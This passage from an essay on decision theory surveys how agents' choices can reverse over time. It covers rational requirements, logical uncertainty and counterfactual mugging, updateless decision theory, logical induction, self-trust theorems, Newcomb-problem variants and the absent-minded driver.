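| Requirement | What it demands | Example | Can reasoning secure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | If you hold certain attitudes, hold a further one | If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | Yes |
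| Consistency | Do not hold certain attitudes together | Do not prefer A to B and also B to A | No |
| Completeness | Hold at least one of certain attitudes | Prefer A, prefer B, or be indifferent | Generally only at the risk of inconsistency |

Closedness requirements have the same if-then form as the rules, so an agent can adopt a matching rule for each one. Dietrich and colleagues prove that the agent can meet all these requirements without making a consistent set of attitudes inconsistent. But an agent that starts with two conflicting attitudes will still have both after any amount of reasoning, so reasoning cannot make it consistent.

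An agent could achieve completeness by adopting an arbitrary rule, such as always preferring A to B. But if it already preferred B to C and C to A, the rule would make its preferences cyclic. Dietrich and colleagues prove more generally that no system of rules can both guarantee completeness and preserve consistency if each attitude that would satisfy a completeness requirement could conflict with something the agent might already hold.

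Suppose the assistant remembers on Friday that it prefers A, and then reasons from the low price to a preference for B. It now holds both preferences. It might conclude that it ought to give one up, but in this model that conclusion would be a third attitude held alongside the two preferences. If it has forgotten Monday's preference for A, it holds only the preference for B and is consistent. All the requirements in the table concern attitudes held at the same time, so an agent can satisfy all of them on both Monday and Friday and still have reversed its decision in between.

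Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning can indirectly help people give up attitudes, for example by undermining the grounds for a belief, which then fades by itself. Some attitudes may also disappear if nothing renews them, or give way to a conflicting attitude that the person has formed consciously. In each case, an automatic process removes the attitude, and the designers of an artificial agent would have to build such a process.

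An artificial agent could also use a kind of rule that Broome rules out. He holds that people can't reason from the absence of an attitude, but Doyle's simple reasons can depend on such an absence. If the assistant stores its preference for A on Monday, the default "B is cheaper, so prefer B, unless you already prefer A" does not apply on Friday, and the assistant stays with A. The negative results therefore hold for reasoners of Broome's kind but not for every artificial agent. The stored preference makes the assistant stable, but it doesn't make the first choice any less arbitrary, because the assistant would have stayed with B if it had considered price first on Monday.

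Dietrich and colleagues apply their results to people who choose x in one context and y in another, although nothing that should matter has changed. They propose that some of these people have made no error, whereas economists often blame faulty reasoning, such as giving in to temptation or using a crude rule of thumb. On their account, these people neither prefer one option nor are indifferent between the two, so their reasoning produces no intention and an automatic process makes the choice. That process may respond to details such as which option looks like the status quo. If this is right, more careful reasoning would not stop these reversals, because the person's reasons would still leave the options unranked.

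### An agent that governs its own reasoning

Doyle wanted artificial agents to manage their own reasoning. In what he called rational self-government, an agent uses what it knows about its abilities and limits to decide what to think about, for how long, and which attitudes to change. He complained that artificial intelligence programs of the 1980s wasted effort on easy but worthless inferences and cut off their calculations at arbitrary points.

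Doyle did not expect such agents to be consistent. An expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, may contain the opinions of several people who disagree. Checking everything for conflicts can take a great deal of computation or even be impossible, so the agent may have to act on a coherent subset of its attitudes, and it may pick a different subset for its next action. Each action makes sense by itself, and only someone who watches the agent over time will see the conflict. He predicted that observers would either construct elaborate explanations of why the agent was rational or conclude that it "does not know what it thinks".

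Doyle compares the agent to a committee in which each attitude is a member with its own ranking. A decision is Pareto optimal if no alternative would satisfy another member without letting down one already satisfied. When one member wants quality and the other wants a low price, A and B are both Pareto optimal, so this standard doesn't decide between them. The committee needs a further rule, but he cites well-known results showing that no voting rule meeting a few mild conditions can guarantee a rational group ranking.

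Another rule is to change as little as possible from one moment to the next. Doyle thought that an agent applying this rule mechanically would discard established truths as readily as rumours, so he wanted the agent's own preferences to determine what it kept. The agent can either judge its possible next states by its present preferences, or accept any next state whose own preferences would rank it at least as high as the alternatives. Suppose the assistant always thinks it best to keep preferring whichever supplier it currently prefers. Under the first method, Monday's preference for A carries over to Friday. Under the second, a switch to B is also acceptable, because the assistant would approve of it afterwards. Only the first method prevents the reversal, and it requires the assistant to have kept Monday's preferences.

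Doyle also describes how an agent could construct the preferences it needs for a particular decision. It starts with an empty "decision situation" and searches its memory for options, likely consequences and relevant preferences. It checks each item for exceptions before adding it, and tries to resolve any conflicts. The agent's provisional choice may change repeatedly as it adds items. It also has to decide when to stop, based partly on how much risk it will accept and whether anything it has not yet considered is likely to change the result. If it likes the provisional choice very much, it may stop unusually early, whereas if it dislikes the likely outcome, it may keep looking for other options or for arguments against the choice. An assistant that begins with quality and likes A may therefore stop before comparing the prices.

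## Thinking longer without observing anything new

An assistant that settles on supplier A might have chosen B if it had thought longer and compared the prices in a file it already had. An agent can also change its mind by working out something nobody has written down for it, such as a digit of pi.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish two reasons for not knowing what a computer will output. One may not know its input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss one didn't see. Or one may know exactly what the computer is doing but not have had time to work out the result, for example if it is checking whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Thinking longer can resolve the question about pi, but learning the result of the coin toss requires an observation. The second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from what one already knows, is called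 logical uncertainty.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow an agent to change its credences by thinking alone. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose a calculation would show that a certain digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, because every claim implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that hasn't done the calculation would do better to give each possible digit a credence of about 10%.

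Suppose such an agent can choose between two free tickets, one paying $10 if a digit it has not yet computed is even and the other paying $8 if the digit is odd. It considers both outcomes equally likely, so it values the tickets at $5 and $4 and prefers the first. It then computes the digit, finds that it is odd, and switches. Only computation changed its preference, but it would have approved of the switch beforehand, because a plan to compute the digit first and then take the winning ticket has an expected value of $9.

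### A demand for $100

In other cases, the earlier self would object. The best-known example is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a predictor asks for money because of how a coin landed. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi.

Suppose that on Monday a reliable predictor tells an agent its terms for the 10,001st decimal digit. If the digit is odd, the predictor will ask for $100 on Friday and give nothing in return. If it is even, the predictor will pay the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been odd. The agent hasn't computed the digit, so being the kind of agent that pays is worth

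½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

Refusing is worth 0, so the agent plans to pay. On Tuesday it computes the digit, which is 5. Paying would now only lose $100, so on Friday it refuses. The agent learns nothing from the request, since it already knew on Tuesday that the request would come.

If q is the agent's credence that the digit is even, the expected value of paying is 10,100q − 100, which is positive whenever q is above 1/101. The agent therefore abandons its plan only once it is about 99% sure that the digit is odd. If it knew that its arithmetic went wrong one time in fifty, on Tuesday evening it would still plan to pay, though Friday's request would remove its remaining doubt.

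In the ticket example, thinking longer raised the value of the agent's choice, judged by its original standard, from $5 to $9. Here, a policy of refusing lowers that value from $4,950 to $0. So on Monday, the agent would give up almost $4,950 for a way to force itself to pay.

### Whether a calculation changes the grounds

On Monday, the agent already had all the facts and definitions it needed to determine the digit. If those were its grounds for deciding, then by Friday it had thought longer and reversed its decision on the same grounds.

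One could instead count every finished calculation as new evidence. In the discussion of the essay *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one commenter imagines a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical question. The commenter sees no reason to treat not knowing what is in the safe differently from not knowing the answer, since the two feel the same. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) partly adopt this approach. When an agent has limited computing power, they treat its full list of beliefs as its "observation", because what it knows depends on which inferences it has made so far.

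A drawback of this second way of counting is that hardly any change of mind would count as a reversal. An agent that reasons its way to each choice is always finishing some inference, so its grounds would never stay the same for long. In the mugging, though, the agent is time-inconsistent on either view, because Monday's plan specified what to do if the digit was odd and so already covered what happened.

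### The updateless answer

An updateless agent picks the policy that its prior beliefs rate best and keeps to it after learning more. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a community reference page, credits the idea to Wei Dai, who published it in 2009. In symbols, the agent follows

π* = the policy π that maximises E_p[u | the agent follows π]

where u is its utility and the expectation uses its prior p, without any later evidence. In the coin version of the mugging, the agent pays even after seeing the coin, because its prior gave both outcomes a probability of one half. It acts like a resolute chooser but doesn't need to have made a plan, since it asks what it would have wanted to commit to.

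*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent that wants to avoid rewriting itself must treat digits of pi in the same way. Suppose an agent can't compute the digit but has to write a program that will face the mugging in its place, and the program will have as much computing power as it needs. The agent will receive the program's winnings and bear its losses. The agent only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. Any agent that bets on digits according to its credences will accept.

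The agent therefore writes a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. If the agent itself would refuse to pay when the digit is that obvious, it has a reason to replace itself with the program. It avoids having this reason only if it keeps acting on its original credences about mathematics forever. The essay calls this conclusion "pretty startling", since the agent would have to keep making sacrifices for the sake of worlds it has proved impossible.

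A commenter on Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory; 2024) offers a more familiar comparison with ordinary bets. Someone who loses a bet that nobody can enforce gains nothing by paying, but people only offer such bets to those they expect to pay.

The argument also depends on how the predictor works. If the problem uses a coin, the predictor can run the agent's program on the message "tails" and see what happens. If it uses a digit that is in fact even, the predictor has to determine what the agent would do if the digit were odd, but an agent that checks the digit will always find that it is even. Consider a program that computes the digit and pays only if it is even. A predictor that simply ran this program would see it pay when the digit was even and reward it, but the program would keep its $100 when the digit was odd. This policy is worth $5,000 in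 advance, slightly more than always paying.

Nesov's predictor closes this loophole by replacing the result of the program's parity check with "odd". It then runs the rest of the program, sees it refuse, and withholds the reward. Commenters objected that the answer then depends on how the predictor alters the program, and asked how it could alter a mind so that 1 was even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* raises a similar difficulty for agents whose beliefs about different areas of mathematics depend on one another, because changing one digit consistently would require changing everything else.

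Another suggestion, from the discussion of the logical-probabilities essay, is to have the predictor compare proofs. It would treat the agent as a payer if "the digit is odd, so the agent pays" had a much shorter proof than "the digit is odd, so the agent refuses". This seems to work when the digit is hard to compute, but not when there is a short proof that the digit is even, because assuming it is odd then gives a contradiction, from which both statements quickly follow. *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* concludes that the problem isn't well defined until someone specifies how the predictor makes its prediction. The case for paying is therefore weaker for digits than for coins, where the predictor needs no such rule.

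### How much to think before committing

Even with a well-defined predictor, an updateless agent has to choose which of its earlier belief states to obey. Before it has done any thinking, it has no sensible credences about mathematics, but after too much thinking it already knows the digit.

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates the cases where this matters from those where it doesn't. Sometimes ignoring a calculation helps the agent that ignores it. For example, a simple predictor might offer an agent a deal only if it can quickly tell that the agent will keep its word. An agent that first works out what the predictor has done and then does whatever suits it best is too complicated for the predictor to trust, so it gets no offer. Demski calls such cases "all-upside" because, whatever its prior was, the agent does better by keeping its decision simple. Counterfactual mugging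 is "mixed-upside" because the agent that pays is worse off and the benefit goes to a possible version of itself that it no longer believes in, so whether the exchange is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior.

Demski asks how much an agent should know about testing for primes when the predictor's offer depends on whether a large number is prime. To see how much this matters, take an invented example in which the predictor names a 100-digit number and offers the same terms as before, paying $10,000 if it is prime and asking for $100 if it is not. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime. This one is composite, but it is not divisible by 2 or 3.

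| What the agent has worked out so far | Credence that the number is prime | Value of being an agent that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it guesses | 50% | 4,950 |
| How common primes of this size are | 0.43% | −56 |
| Also that 2 does not divide it | 0.87% | −12 |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | 1.30% | 32 |
| That the number has a factor | 0% | −100 |

The agent would commit to paying, then to refusing, then to paying again, and finally to refusing. Each row is a reasonable summary of what the agent had worked out by then, except perhaps the first, where the case for paying is strongest. Demski concludes that no obvious line separates being too updateless from not being updateless enough, and suggests that agents may need a separate, rougher method for mixed-upside cases.

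One proposal in the discussion of Demski's essay is for the agent to spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a program and to run that program from then on. The objection is that the choice could be terrible, since the agent's beliefs may still be badly wrong. Another commenter notes that an agent too weak to compute a digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute, so it can't rule out that a little more thinking would produce the answer. It might still guess from experience that the digit is hard to compute.

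The agent should also consider why the predictor picked this question. If the predictor picks only digits it already knows are odd, it will never pay the $10,000, and an agent that knows this should refuse even before computing the digit.

A simpler rule is to update on every calculation but not on observations. An agent following this rule would pay in the coin version and refuse in the digit version. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would have to accept that its Monday self would want to bind it.

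### Logical induction and UDT 1.01

Logical induction is a method for assigning credences to mathematical claims and improving them with more computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each credence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Their criterion requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, if a number's digits are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents. If it stayed at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader could keep making money by selling the shares. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, and prove that its credences become consistent in the limit and that it learns to trust its later credences more than its present ones.

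That trust helps the agent with the two tickets, which has good reason to wait for a better credence. It doesn't remove the conflict in the mugging, where a better credence leads the agent to break its plan. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. Demski and colleagues describe the prior of an agent with limited computing power as "terrible", because the early credences of a logical inductor can be almost anything.

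UDT 1.01, a variant that the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor developed in 2024, tries to make early beliefs usable by treating them as a procedure that the later agent can consult, instead of a finished list. When the later agent asks a question, the early self may think about it for a time proportional to the question's length. A question about the trillionth digit of pi is short, but the digit takes a lot of work to compute, so the early self remains undecided and the agent pays. If the predictor asks about the first decimal digit, the early self can answer 1, and the agent keeps its money. If the predictor specified the billionth digit by counting up to it one by one, the question would be long enough for the early self to compute the digit, so the agent would again refuse to pay.

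Ordinary logical inductors can't answer questions in this way, because the price of each claim may depend on the prices of all the others. Diffractor solves this by sorting claims into finite groups, for example by length, and letting each price depend only on claims in the same or earlier groups. The inductor then needs to settle only finitely many prices to compute what its credence in a long claim would have been. The restriction also prevents it from using its beliefs about much longer claims to correct its beliefs about short ones. Its early beliefs about extremely long claims may still be worthless.

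When an action affects possibilities the agent has since ruled out, UDT 1.01 also has the agent obey the latest earlier self that could still have made a commitment but didn't yet know how things would turn out. The agent therefore keeps what it had learned up to that point. Its earlier selves also have limited influence, so it may break a commitment if the stakes turn out to be much higher than those selves expected. These ideas don't yet form a complete agent, because Diffractor hasn't managed to combine the modified inductor with the decision rule.

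### Facing facts eventually

Early beliefs can also do harm by including too many possibilities. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes an agent that starts out thinking it is equally likely to be on Earth or in "Lizard World", where lizards reward agents for updating on what they learn. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth refuses every counterfactual mugging, however much evidence it gets that there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and a broad prior is likely to contain many worlds like Lizard World.

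One critic objected that an ordinary Bayesian could also waste its life on a false belief, such as that it will go to heaven if it never eats apples. Demski replied that the updateless agent is worse off because it keeps serving Lizard World after it stops believing that Lizard World exists. Another critic suggested that equally many worlds might have the opposite incentive, which would cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

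Demski's essay considers a requirement called eventual learning, which lets an agent be updateless about any fact for a while but not forever. Suppose the predictor returns every week and demands payment over the same digit. A fully updateless agent pays every time because, judged by its prior, each week's exchange is as good as the first. An agent that satisfies eventual learning pays for some weeks and then stops. Its earlier self would want to prevent it from stopping, so the requirement gives up some time consistency. Demski doesn't firmly endorse the requirement, and several readers said they would be content to keep paying.

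### When an earlier stage leaves a later one alone

*Understanding Trust* defines this kind of consistency precisely. One stage of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other stage when given the opportunity. Monday's agent doesn't trust a Friday self that acts on the computed digit. Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would trust all its later stages.

Whether self-modification can benefit an agent is easiest to answer for UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy at the outset. In a fair world, an agent's results depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better.

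Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation has already made every decision, leaving none for the later stages. A realistic agent can't foresee every situation, so it has to trust a later stage based on what it knows about how that stage makes decisions, without knowing what the stage will do.

A UDT 1.0 agent comes closer to this because it chooses a response to each situation separately, still using its prior. But its responses may be poorly coordinated. Suppose somebody asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, its best response is red. Such an agent would gain by turning itself into UDT 1.1, so a proof that it trusts itself has to rule out such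 problems.

The most detailed theorem in the paper does this for an agent that is uncertain about its later choices and knows only that each later stage will follow the same decision rule. The theorem also assumes fairness, allows each modification to change only one response, and requires the agent to expect that its separately chosen responses will fit together. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent's estimate of a choice it has not yet made is at least as high as the value of the best joint plan. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned technical note, shows that if the estimate falls short by at most ε, the agent can expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself.

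The theorems in *Understanding Trust* don't cover an agent that is still working out its mathematics. For that case, Demski and colleagues have only conjectures, which they illustrate with a biased coin. A predictor shows the agent some practice tosses, then tosses the coin again. It asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if heads has a probability above 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

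By analogy, an agent should use only the calculations that the predictor holds fixed when it considers the other outcome. In the prime example, the agent would take account of divisibility by 2 and 3 only if the predictor did too. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to turn this into a general rule, partly because it is unclear what counts as a single observation when an agent is only thinking.

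A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay doubts that updateless agents would trust themselves even without this complication. Suppose a programmer can either make an AI system take some action or let the system decide for itself a thousand years later. The programmer's decision probably correlates well with what other humans would do, while the system's decision correlates better with what other superintelligent systems would do. An earlier stage that cares about these correlations could therefore prefer to make the decision itself, even if the later stage would use the same rule and choose the same action. The reply was that the theory would need to assume this difference away, as every result of this kind depends on some assumption about the environment. The commenter agreed that the assumption would be enough, but not that it was likely to be true.

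## Decisions that depend on beliefs about oneself

Beth chose her route to the cafe by predicting what she would do near the Donut Store. The best route depended on her prediction, but choosing a route did not make her doubt it. In other problems, an agent's beliefs about its own choice determine which option looks best, and making the choice changes those beliefs. The agent may choose one option and find that another now looks better, or take the first step of a plan and no longer have a reason to take the second.

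### A plan that is best only if one will not follow it

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would take both. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it, so it favours taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls the act's efficacy, as opposed to its auspiciousness. It favours taking both boxes, because the agent can no longer affect what is in the opaque box and gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether or not the opaque box is empty.

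Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, analyses a two-stage version of Newcomb's problem called Newcomb Insurance With A Coin, adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees which of these it chooses but not how the coin lands. Before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent learns nothing relevant between the two stages.

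| Plan | Payoff if she predicted one box | Payoff if she predicted two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "right" | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss the coin, bet "wrong" | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Let q be the agent's credence that she predicted one box. A causal agent holds q fixed when it compares plans, because its choice can't alter a past prediction. Taking two boxes and betting "wrong" is then worth 200q − 25 dollars, more than any other plan when q is above ½. But q is above ½ only while the agent expects to take one box. Once it settles on taking two, q drops to about 0 and the plan is worth −$25. Similarly, taking one box and betting "wrong" is the best plan only while the agent expects to take two boxes.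 Tossing the coin keeps q at ½, where all three plans with a "wrong" bet are worth $75. Tossing and betting "wrong" is therefore the only plan the agent can settle on without making another look better.

An agent that faces the two choices one at a time reasons differently. After taking one box, it is sure that the predictor foresaw this, so it will bet "right". Knowing this at the first stage, an agent that expects to take one box compares $125 for taking one with $25 for taking both, and takes one. An agent that expects to take both compares $25 for taking both with −$75 for taking one, and takes both. Each choice is therefore stable, as is tossing the coin, which is worth $75. Schwarz thinks that an agent should pick the best of its stable choices, so the agent takes one box, bets "right" and collects $125.

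The agent therefore does better if it can't choose the whole plan at once. Beth and the gym member would have given something up to control their later selves, but this agent should refuse such control even if it is free. The predictor fills the box for an agent that can settle on taking one box, and this agent can do so only if it can't yet control its bet. For any given contents of the box, control would do no harm. If the box is full, choosing the whole plan at once and choosing one step at a time are both worth $125. If it is empty, choosing the whole plan leads to the plan with the coin, which is worth $25, while choosing one step at a time loses $75.

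Ahmed used the original case, without the coin, against causal decision theory. The usual argument for taking two boxes is that an agent should not choose an act when it knows that an alternative would leave it better off. Yet the agent that takes one box and bets "right" ends up $50 worse off, whatever the predictor did, than if it had taken two and bet "wrong". Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that the agent never has a choice between those two sequences. It does not control its later bet when it picks boxes, and it can't change the boxes when it bets. Two prisoners who betray each other are in a similar position, since neither could have brought about mutual silence alone. This is a good defence of each separate choice, but on this view the best plan can still differ from the best individual choices, even when the agent's goals and information stay the same.

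### Four versions of dynamic consistency

Whether causal decision theory is consistent over time depends on what one means by consistency and on which version of the theory one uses. In the permissive version, an agent may choose any option that has the highest expected utility on the assumption that it will choose it. The best-equilibrium version, which Schwarz prefers, allows only the best of these options. He compares four principles:

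| Principle | Permissive version | Best-equilibrium version |
|---|---|---|
| If a plan is rational to choose, each act in it is rational to choose when its time comes | Holds, except possibly in some unusual cases | Fails in Newcomb Insurance With A Coin |
| If a plan has the highest expected utility, so does each act in it after the earlier acts | Fails | Fails |
| If a plan is rational to choose, the rest of it is still rational to choose after the earlier acts | Holds | Fails in Two Buttons |
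| If a plan is best assuming the agent follows it, each act in it is best on the same assumption | Holds if the agent knows what it would do after any present choice | Same |

The second principle fails because of plans like taking two boxes and betting "wrong", which look best only to an agent that won't follow them. The fourth avoids this by assuming that the agent follows the plan. Schwarz's proof of it also needs a technical assumption about what the agent would do later if it acted as planned now. In the unusual cases in the first row, the agent can't tell which of two equally good options its later self would pick.

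The third principle is the most popular in the literature, but it is easier to satisfy than the first. In Newcomb Insurance With A Coin, the third principle holds because an agent that had already tossed the coin would still want to bet "wrong", but the first fails because the agent would not toss the coin.

In Two Buttons, an agent can press or not press each of two buttons in turn, and a predictor has foreseen both choices. If she foresaw that the agent would press only the first, it gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If she foresaw anything else, it gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. Planning to press only the first button is unstable, because an agent with that plan would expect $12 from following it and $15 from pressing neither. The only stable plan is to press both, for $10. Once the agent has pressed the first button, however, it can no longer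 press neither, so stopping there becomes stable and pays $12. A best-equilibrium agent therefore drops its plan to press both, even though it has learned only that it pressed the first button as intended.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raised a harder case in reply to Schwarz. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the next one and a bill for $100 in the one after that. If the agent's credence that it will keep its box is x, keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and swapping is worth 100x − 60. Swapping is $40 better whatever x is, so the agent always pays. But it makes no sense to plan to swap A for B when the agent could plan to take B and keep it. Schwarz called the case worrying, even though he answered that no plan is rational to choose here unless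 the agent can randomise, and that an agent that sees the result of its randomising has learned something new.

### Deliberation that changes its own inputs

An agent's leaning towards an act can be evidence of what a predictor foresaw, so its reasons for acting may change while it deliberates. The philosopher Brian Skyrms began modelling this process in 1982, with a comparison of causal and evidential reasoning described in *Dynamic Deliberation*. The agent starts with a probability for each act it might choose. It calculates expected utilities, shifts probability towards acts that have higher expected utility than its current mixture of acts, and treats its new leaning as information about the world. It repeats this until the probabilities stop changing. Pacuit notes in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that, if we ignore the resources that thinking uses, the agent can only decide on an act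 that is an equilibrium of this process. The equilibrium may be a firm decision or a stable state of indecision.

Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* discusses a man who knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. If he leans towards Aleppo, he expects Death in Aleppo, and Damascus looks safer. As he shifts towards Damascus, Aleppo starts to look safer instead. A deliberator who adjusts gradually ends up evenly divided between the two cities.

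The same method shows why the two ways of choosing differ in Newcomb Insurance. Let p be the agent's probability of taking one box, which it also uses as its credence that the predictor foresaw one box. If the agent is choosing a whole plan, two boxes and a "wrong" bet look best when p is above ½, which lowers p, while one box and a "wrong" bet look best when p is below ½, which raises it. Deliberation therefore brings p back to ½. If the agent is choosing only the boxes and expects to bet "right", one box is worth 200p − 75 and two are worth 25. One box looks better when p is above ½, so any slight leaning toward either choice grows stronger.

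A decision can also reverse because of where the agent starts. An agent that starts at 55% on Monday takes one box, but if it starts the same problem at 45% on Friday, it takes two, even though it calculates correctly both times. The agent's grounds have changed if they include its first leaning, but nothing about the boxes or its goals explains the difference. Schwarz suggests that some assumptions about deliberation might instead favour remaining undecided. His best-equilibrium rule removes the dependence on the starting point by comparing all the stable choices and picking the one worth $125.

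### Building consistency into the planner

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines both theories for agents that act and observe repeatedly. Evidential decision theory has two extensions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence about the next observation. The corresponding extensions of causal decision theory give the same prediction of the next observation, because an agent that imagines intervening on its later actions gets no evidence from them.

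An example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats illustrates the evidential versions. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws that conclusion only when it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor first.

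All three versions are time-consistent by construction, because the agent cares about rewards up to a fixed date and calculates the value of each action from the later actions it will actually take. Everitt and colleagues call time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", since it means that the agent predicted its own actions wrongly. A policy-evidential agent therefore can't make rain seem unlikely by planning to act out of character if it rains, because it would usually have no reason to carry out the plan once it was raining.

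These agents are sophisticated planners, and two more versions of Newcomb's problem show how they take their own later choices into account. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because the fine makes taking only the opaque box the better choice, which leads the predictor to fill that box. In the other, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents decline to look, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents.

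Everitt and colleagues therefore do not show that causal or evidential reasoning is consistent in itself. Their recursion also affects the causal agent's choices, because later steps are valued using the beliefs the agent will hold at that point, when its earlier action already counts as evidence. In Newcomb Insurance, all the money arrives after the second stage, so their formula counts the good news from taking one box as a reason to take it. The agent takes one box and bets "right", as Schwarz recommends, but for a different reason.

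### The absent-minded driver

An agent's beliefs about itself can upset its plan even without a predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he will not remember passing the first.

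If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1, while always exiting is worth 0. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving there seems to be worth 2, even though he knew all along that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. The argument for leaving is also self-defeating, because a driver who leaves at exits would have left at the first one, so he must be at the first exit now and should drive on.

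Randomising helps, because it gives him some chance of getting home. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the plan is worth

p² · 1 + p(1 − p) · 4 = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. A driver who follows it reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips. At an exit, his credence that it is the first should therefore be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Call this credence α. If he now considers a new p for the rest of the trip, its value seems to be

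α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The second term applies if he is already at the second exit, where continuing pays 1 and leaving pays 4. The expression is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α is 0.6. By this calculation, changing p from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit determines only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Leaving is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he is at the first exit, which has probability 0.6, continuing takes him to the second, where his plan is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2. If he is at the second, which has probability 0.4, continuing takes him to the motel, which is worth 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has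 no reason to depart from the plan.

The calculation that favours continuing with probability 1/3 assumes that the driver can change what he will do at the next exit but not what he did at the last one. He assigns a 0.4 chance to already being at the second exit, which is right only if he continued with probability 2/3 at the first. But he would have reasoned the same way there. If he continued with probability 1/3 at both exits, his average payoff would be 1.00, less than the plan's 1.33.

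In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object that the driver might also consider changing his plan for later exits. They ask why he should treat a change now as a one-off when he will soon be in the same situation. If he can control this exit and any later one, but not earlier ones, his only stable rule is to continue with probability 4/9. Wei Dai's essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that if the driver can't randomise, neither always leaving nor always continuing is stable by Aumann and colleagues' standard.

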